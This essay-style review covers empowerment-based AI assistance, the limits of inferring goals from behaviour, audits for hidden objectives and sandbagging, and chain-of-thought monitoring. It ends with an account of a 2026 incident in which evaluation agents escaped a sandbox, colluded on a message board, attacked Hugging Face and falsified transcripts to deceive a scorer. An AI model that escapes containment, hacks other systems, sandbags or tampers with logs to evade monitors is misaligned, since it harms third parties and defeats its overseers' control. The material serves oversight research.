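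Minsky's B-brain intervenes when the A-brain's own activity goes wrong, often by suppressing part of that activity, which takes an option away. An assistant that maximises empowerment instead changes the agent's surroundings, and it doesn't wait for a sign of trouble. If an agent in the open corridor keeps walking back and forth between two cells, a B-brain would interrupt it, but the assistant would find nothing to improve. If the agent keeps pushing at the locked door, a B-brain could make it stop, while the assistant would unlock the door.

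Unlike a B-brain, the assistant also needs to know what the agent's actions do in the world, and only the agent's goal is hidden from it.

### Tests against assistants that infer goals

The usual approach is to infer what a person wants from their behaviour, which is difficult because the same behaviour may fit several goals. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) compared this approach with assisting without inferring goals, using a simulated grid. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, who moved towards a goal whenever possible. The assistant could move the blocks and observe the person but couldn't see the goal.

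One assistant tried to increase the person's empowerment. The others kept a list of candidate goals and updated the probability of each after each of the person's moves. Each arrangement had 100 trials, and the average number of steps excludes failed trials.

| Assistant | Success, person in corner | Steps | Success, person in centre | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
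| Infers goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers goal from every space in the grid | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the goal worked better when the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals, while increasing the person's empowerment was slower but more dependable. Goal inference failed when an assistant that was mistaken or unsure about the goal moved a block on top of it. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it never moved the block away. Du and colleagues note that switching to the empowerment method at that point would have uncovered the goal.

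They also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot that couldn't see the flags shared the controls. People landed successfully in 17% of games with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one whose training included a small bonus for empowerment. The second copilot tended to slow and steady the craft, although it hadn't been explicitly programmed to do so.

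However, both copilots also received a reward during training for landing in the right place. The experiment therefore shows that empowerment can usefully supplement information about the goal, but not that it can replace that information. Players did not report a clearly greater sense of control with the second copilot after the researchers corrected for the number of questions asked.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) tested an assistant in a more complicated setting, the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The assistant learned to increase *effective empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actions affect the future given how that person actually behaves. This is easier to estimate from data than the original measure because the assistant doesn't have to work out how the person could behave.

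The human player was a program trained to imitate people. With the empowerment assistant, the pair averaged 72, 8.4 and 91 points in three kitchens, compared with 59, 6.0 and 69 when the assistant acted at random. An assistant that inferred the player's rewards did about as well as the random one in two kitchens and much worse in the third, scoring 39. These results are encouraging for the empowerment method, but its lead over the reward-inferring assistant may be due as much to the weakness of that particular assistant as to the strength of the method.

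In one game, the assistant waited for the player to put an onion in an empty pot and then added a second onion to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. It was following the player's lead instead of choosing the quickest way to finish a dish.

Oddly, someone who always walks right in the corridor has an effective empowerment of zero, because their choice of action never varies. Unlocking the door on the left would not change this. The measure makes more sense when an assistant calculates it across many people or occasions with different goals.

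### Leaving the decisions to the person

AI coding assistants often write a long block of code that starts well and then does something the programmer didn't want. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) describes an assistant trained to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

They took existing programs, cut each one off at a random point and used a language model to estimate how predictable the next tokens were. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.98 and 0.3. Their combined probability is 0.95 after one token, 0.86 after two, 0.84 after three and 0.25 after four. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant would learn to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

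This relates to empowerment because someone typing predictable text has little influence over how the program turns out. But unpredictability only sets an upper limit on influence. For example, it may be hard to predict whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "sum", but the choice has little effect on the program.

Ellis and colleagues first used another language model as the programmer. On competition problems, their assistant raised that model's success rate by an average of 192% compared with an assistant that had learned from the same programs but didn't use predictability to decide where to stop.

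Eighteen people then tried the new assistant and an untrained version of the same model that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. Of the 18, 78% said they would prefer to use the new one. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

The new assistant also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and they were about half as long. Some people may simply have liked being interrupted less. But in the simulated tests, limiting an untrained assistant to 10 tokens did not produce the same improvement in correct programs, so brevity is probably not the whole explanation.

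It is debatable how blind this assistant is to the programmer's goals. The model that estimated predictability saw the code but not the problem the programmer was solving, and no part of the method specifies a goal. But predicting what someone will type next usually requires some idea of what they are trying to write.

### Goals that require giving something up

An assistant that maximises empowerment can obstruct people who want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family deciding to have a child. The family will have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but an assistant should not try to prevent the birth.

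The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Lunar Lander. When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can still reach more places than one that has landed. In the corridor, if someone locked the door to sleep safely, the assistant would unlock it.

Giving empowerment less weight reduces the problem, but the assistant then needs another way to decide what to do. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. Ellis and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having the assistant stop at important choices, so the person can still choose to give something up.

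An option may also be useless because the person doesn't know about it. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes *objective empowerment*, the control an agent could have in principle, from *subjective empowerment*, the control it believes it has. If the assistant unlocks the door silently, only objective empowerment rises. The assistant may therefore have to tell the person what has changed.

### Harm to other people

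Giving one person more control can leave someone else with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small simulated grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant with rewards only for helping the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

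The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Assistant that increases the user's empowerment | Assistant that infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These figures don't show how large the losses were, but the researchers examined some of the worst cases. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

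Goal inference did much worse when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The assistant that increased empowerment was less likely to do this because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Its better result may therefore depend on that assumption rather than on empowerment itself.

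The assistant could instead try to increase the empowerment of both people. In 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander, an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and someone has to decide how much each person should count. With more bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each of them could take.

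### The difficulty of estimating empowerment

The calculation is easy in the corridor because there are only nine sequences of two moves, but for 20 moves there are about 3.5 billion. If outcomes are random, the assistant also has to find the way of choosing actions that carries the most information. This maximum is the channel capacity, which *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls "notoriously expensive to compute". Researchers usually approximate it.

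For Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues simulated 10 random continuations from each position and measured the variance of the craft's final positions. This is quick, but variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. For example, an agent that can reach two cells 10 apart has a variance of 25 and an empowerment of 1 bit, while one that can reach five neighbouring cells has a variance of 2 and an empowerment of 2.32 bits.

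The approximation worked well in the simple grid, where the person reached the goal in at least 99% of trials but took longer. When Myers and colleagues tried it in grids with more obstacles, it did worse than acting at random. An assistant can therefore fail because it estimates empowerment badly, even when more empowerment would have helped.

### Which states count as different?

Suppose the assistant in the corridor can either unlock the door or give the person a remote control that sets the lights to any of four colours without using a move. With the door unlocked, the person can reach five cells, or 2.32 bits. With the remote control, the person can reach only three cells but can combine each with four colours, which makes 12 states, or 3.58 bits. If the colours count as different states, the assistant will hand over the remote control and leave the door locked.

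Someone has to decide which features of the future count, such as colour. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a mathematical "sensor" selects the parts of the future that the agent seeks to control. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that the result also depends on how far ahead the calculation extends and how finely it distinguishes outcomes. These choices introduce some knowledge of what matters to people, but much less than a statement of what one person wants now.

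In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) give an example of how badly the wrong choice can turn out. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. An assistant can either help with the goals or activate a board of seven useless switches.

With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With real help, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the board, even though the person could then never reach a goal.

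Myers and colleagues prove that empowerment does guarantee a certain level of success under some conditions. Over a long enough period:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is effective empowerment, β measures how consistently the person chooses better actions, e is about 2.72, and J is the reward the person gets, averaged over all the goals they might have. But the proof assumes these goals are spread evenly over every possible state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. If nobody values most of the states, high empowerment no longer guarantees much.

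They compare empowerment with a measure of *individual power*, which starts from a list of candidate goals:

I = log₂ (sum of C(g)^ζ over all goals g)

C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they tried. The number ζ is at least 1, and higher values give more weight to goals the person can achieve reliably. In the example, real help makes all four goals certain, so I = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The switches make every C(g) zero, so they get the lowest possible score.

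The two measures can disagree even when every outcome is on the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this kind, each with 50 starting states. They ranked the states once by empowerment and once by a quantity that rises with individual power. The average rank correlation was 0.58.

An assistant that uses individual power doesn't have to work out which goal a person has, but it needs a list of possible goals that includes the person's actual goal. If that goal is missing, the assistant has no reason to keep it within reach. In the grid tests by Du and colleagues, when both candidate goals were wrong, goal inference failed in 45% of trials with the person in the centre.

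## What stays hidden when only behaviour is watched?

Behaviour depends on both an agent's goals and how well it pursues them, and an observer sees only the combined result. This makes it difficult for an assistant that needs a list of someone's possible goals to work them out from what the person does.

Suppose a shopping agent must repeatedly choose between two kettles that differ only in price. It always buys the more expensive one, on which the seller pays the agent's developer a commission. At least three explanations fit this behaviour. The middle columns give the value the agent would place on each purchase.

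| What the agent wants | Expensive kettle | Cheap kettle | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| To earn the commission | 1 | 0 | Takes the option it values most |
| To save its user money | −1 | 0 | Takes the option it values least, because a programmer reversed a comparison |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule to buy the expensive one |

All three agents leave the same record, but the right response depends on which explanation is correct. A programmer could repair the second agent by correcting one line, while the first agent's user should probably stop trusting it with other purchases too.

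Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They describe an agent by a *reward function*, R, which gives each action in each situation a value from −1 to 1, and a *planner*, p, which turns the reward function into a *policy*, π, a rule for what to do in every situation:

p(R) = π

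An observer who knows an agent's policy π has to infer both its reward function R and the planner p that turns R into π. The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because a planner can produce π whatever the reward function is. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

More observation doesn't reveal an agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy and can predict everything it will do, and the observer still can't determine the goal. An assistant that guesses the goal can also go badly wrong, because whatever it does, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

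Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function reproduces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The fixed-rule explanation is hardly longer than the policy, so it is one of the simplest available. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the first two rows of the table, turns an explanation into its opposite and takes very little extra code.

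This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, so the result holds only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense nobody has fully defined.

The observer therefore needs an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour, for example that the agent is fairly competent. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational. It is less clear which assumptions to make about a machine, because a reversed comparison is an ordinary programming mistake.

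An auditor has only a finite record, and goals that lead to the same actions in the recorded cases may lead to different actions in the next one. If the seller moved the commission to the cheap kettle, the first agent would switch to it and the other two would not. A goal is *identifiable* when the available observations fit that goal and no relevantly different one, so the kettle agent's goal is not identifiable from its purchases. Pentland's claim that inputs and outputs are enough would be correct for a supervisor who knew the whole policy and could therefore check every action in advance and ignore the goal.

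### Cases that look the same

An auditor who sees only the purchases has to treat the three kettle agents alike, however carefully they study the record. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states the general principle as a lemma. Let P(s) be what a supervisor perceives in situation s, and suppose it computes its verdict, f(s), from that perception alone. Then:

if P(s) = P(s′), then f(s) = f(s′)

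In other words, a supervisor must give the same verdict on all situations that look identical to it. Grouping situations this way produces what mathematicians call a *partition*. The lemma complements Kumar and colleagues' condition for when a judge has enough information. Failing to distinguish two cases is harmless if both deserve the same verdict.

Mahran assumes that the supervisor responds only to what it perceives of the situation and carries no memory from one case to the next. Any random choice counts as part of the situation. Mahran also treats two situations as either distinguishable or not, whereas a real neural network may distinguish them only partly. The work is a single-author preprint, but the lemma follows almost immediately from the definitions, so there is little to dispute. The assumptions matter more for the conclusions Mahran draws from the lemma.

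A system is *sandbagging* when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If a model can draw every distinction that some weaker model draws, it can in principle give exactly the weaker model's replies. Nobody who reads only the replies could then tell the two apart. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model has an ability, but they cannot show that it lacks one unless the model cooperates. The proof of this shows only that a perfect imitation exists, not that a model could work it out, and an imperfect imitation might be detectable.

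An extra monitor adds information only if it distinguishes two cases that the existing monitors cannot. If one program already counts repeated commands in a log, a second that does the same adds nothing, but one that records how much data the agent sends over the network might. Keeping several records also limits what an agent can hide by falsifying one of them. If the supervisor checks all the records for consistency, the agent can hide only differences that none of the others show. For example, an agent that could rewrite its action log but not the network record might hide which of two small files it opened, but not a large upload.

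### Looking for a planted objective

The kettle example and the lemma show what behaviour cannot reveal in principle, but they leave open how well auditors do in practice when they can choose what to ask a model with a hidden goal.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a goal in a language model and asked other researchers to find it. The goal was to do whatever the model believed would get high scores from *reward models*, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases, including some that appeared only in the documents, and further training taught it not to admit what it was doing.

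Four teams who did not know the goal then had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect the fourth team's difficulty. Chocolate in an odd place is a clue, but it fits many goals, including simply liking chocolate. However, this was only one team, and it may have been unlucky or less experienced. The successful teams could also both look inside the model and search training data that contained the invented documents. Reading a system's training data is quite different from the access that Minsky gave the B-brain, so the result doesn't show that the teams succeeded because they had access to the system's internal activity.

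Auditors without access to a model's internals have done better in later tests. Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. One of the most effective ways to uncover the fact was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to its internals. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models that have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, and tests an AI investigator on them with various tools. The investigator did best with tools that used only inputs and outputs, especially those in which other models wrote widely varied questions.

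Input-output access can be enough to find a hidden goal, at least when the auditor chooses the inputs, which allows much more than reading a log does. The kettle agent's auditor, for example, could set up a sale in which the cheap kettle carried the commission and see which kettle the agent bought.

These auditors also knew there was something to find. If an auditor examines an ordinary model for three days and finds nothing, the model may have no hidden goal, or the auditor may have missed it. In *AuditBench*, success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so the results may not apply to a goal that arose by accident. The auditors also read and understood the answers and were looking specifically for the goal, so none of them were content-blind.

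### Watching actions and reading the reasoning

A supervisor that reads an agent's chain of thought has a second source of evidence. By Mahran's criterion, this evidence helps if it distinguishes cases that look the same from the agent's actions alone. For example, a coding agent might change a test because the test was wrong, or because the agent could not get its program to pass. The edit could be the same in both cases, but the reasoning might differ.

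*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports how much more cheating a monitor catches when it can read an agent's reasoning as well as see its actions. The agent, a model in training at OpenAI, had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The monitor, GPT-4o, caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the agent's actions and 95% when it also read the reasoning. Even with actions alone, the monitor was not content-blind, since it could read and understand the code. A monitor that only counted commands would presumably have caught less, because an agent can cheat without repeating commands.

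*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to a wider range of tests. It scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it flags by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

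A model's final answer often leaves out what its reasoning reveals. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines models given a misleading hint along with a question. A monitor that reads only the answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. For two of the models it would miss over 90%, though for one of them this was partly because some output had been cut short. The answer mentioned the hint when the reasoning did not in only 0.5% of cases.

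Reading the reasoning wasn't enough either, because in 11.8% of cases the model didn't acknowledge the hint anywhere. The paper suggests detecting these cases may require access to the model's internal activity.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in models that pass information through the same layers several times before writing each word. Monitoring only their actions worked much less well than monitoring their reasoning. In several examples from one small model, more passes made the final answer shorter, and it no longer included an explanation of how a cue in the question had affected it. That explanation still appeared in the reasoning.

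*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a condition that must hold for reading the reasoning to help. If X is the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output, then:

I(Z; O given X) > 0

The left side measures how much a reader can learn about the output from the reasoning, beyond what they could learn from the prompt. If a model's reasoning were always just "I will think about this carefully", the quantity would be zero, and a monitor would gain nothing from reading the reasoning. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a real monitor may fail to understand reasoning that an ideal one could use.

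Training pressure can make a model's reasoning text less informative, so the advantage of reading it may not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the advantage should last longest on difficult tasks, where a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed.

There are already signs that chains of thought are becoming less revealing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag undetected and could sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks unnoticed.

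Astra can evade monitoring when told to, but this doesn't show that it does so otherwise, and OpenAI reports no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as reporting that monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard tests, which don't encourage the model to evade monitoring.

The decline also makes other results harder to interpret. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, and its separate tests of whether the model respects security boundaries support that conclusion. But if the monitor relied partly on reasoning text, some of the difference could be due to Astra leaving less evidence in that text.

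### Behaviour is what does the harm

A hidden goal harms nobody if it never affects what a system does. A defender of purely behavioural supervision can therefore argue that it doesn't matter whether the kettle agent is corrupt or broken, as long as someone notices that it is overpaying. On this view, supervisors should look for harmful actions and need not work out the motives behind them.

An intrusion in July 2026 is a rough test of this argument. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether AI agents can exploit security flaws in software, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied their software packages, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,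 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Signs of trouble had appeared much earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training had been leaving one another notes in Artifactory since May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The later signs came mostly from automated systems.

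| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for ones that respond | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of Artifactory under heavy use | Responders found an unauthorised administrator-level user and rebuilt the service. Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
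| By 13 July | Hugging Face's detection system connected several anomalies | Hugging Face cut off the intruders and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI detected unusual requests involving identities and permissions | OpenAI investigated, and found evidence of a link to the attack the next day |

OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. Agents had set it off by breaking into OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the events leading to the Hugging Face attack. The company took another day to connect the alert to that attack. Its responders made the connection through Hugging Face credentials they found among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion.

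Interpreting these signals didn't require knowing the agents' goals. A port sweep is suspicious whether its purpose is to get money or a better test score. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is an even clearer case, because the company did not know whose agents they were or which model they used. Its system used a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise, and linked several of them. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what the intruders had done.

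The supervisors did need to know what the agents were allowed to do, because an administrator account is a fault only if nobody authorised it. The rule "No agent may create an administrator account" is a safety property of the kind discussed earlier.

This kind of rule misses harmful plans made of permitted steps. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for Artifactory, and the agents used them to write the early notes without exploiting any flaw. One note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" A supervisor that checked only permissions would have recorded an agent saving a file. It would have had to read the note to recognise a request for unauthorised help.

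The incident also fits the claim that a supervisor can detect problems well and still fail to correct them. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and its investigators identified the message board. But in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not appreciate how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

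Knowing the agents' task may even have made the June alarm seem less serious, because a port sweep could easily look like normal work in an evaluation of hacking ability. A responder who knew nothing about ExploitGym might have stopped the sweep sooner, but would also have stopped much legitimate testing.

### What the agents' reasoning added

The agents' actions showed that they had broken into Hugging Face, but not why. According to OpenAI's report, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR's investigators concluded that the agents' main goal was to find out how the evaluation scored them. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but they left much of the analysis to AI systems they describe as often unreliable.

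According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, the secret codes that would prove they had completed their tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flags in the intended way, so they searched private datasets for information that would help them fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Nobody watching the searches could have guessed that the agents were trying to get past one.

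The difference affects the remedy. If the agents had only wanted answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on restricting access to them. That would not have stopped agents that already had the flags and wanted to disguise how they got them.

Reading the reasoning also helps distinguish a bad goal from a mistake. An agent might attack another company because it wrongly believes it has permission, and clearer instructions could be enough to fix that. METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. A chain of thought can be misleading, so this doesn't settle what the agents wanted, but their actions alone would have fitted either explanation.

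In one respect, the agents' reasoning was more trustworthy than the record of their actions. Some agents found a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, while METR says agents did alter outputs in the transcripts it received. The alterations METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out more elaborate ones.

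The agents apparently did not try to falsify their reasoning, and often stated openly that they were trying to deceive the scorer. They also had to take visible steps to set up the false records. As Mahran's result about multiple records suggests, a supervisor that relied on the reported commands alone might have believed them, but one that compared them with the agent's reasoning and earlier actions could have found the deception.

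It is less certain that reading the reasoning would have prevented the attack. OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also has a system in which another model reviews certain tool calls before an agent carries them out. It says this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI made both claims after studying the incident, and METR did not assess the company's safeguards. If both claims are right, checking actions could also have worked, provided the reviewer understood the actions and saw them before they took effect.

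A supervisor may also have been able to intervene before the agents did anything wrong. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to end up there. Without understanding hacking, a supervisor could have ended a run after noticing that the agent had used an unusual amount of computing time without success. This resembles Minsky's idea of acting on a precursor, but it would also have ended some runs in which an agent was slowly solving a difficult problem.

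OpenAI has since changed how it responds to the most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, uncertainty about what the agents were trying to do would have been a reason to stop them. The rule will also interrupt legitimate work whenever staff cannot explain a false alarm in time.
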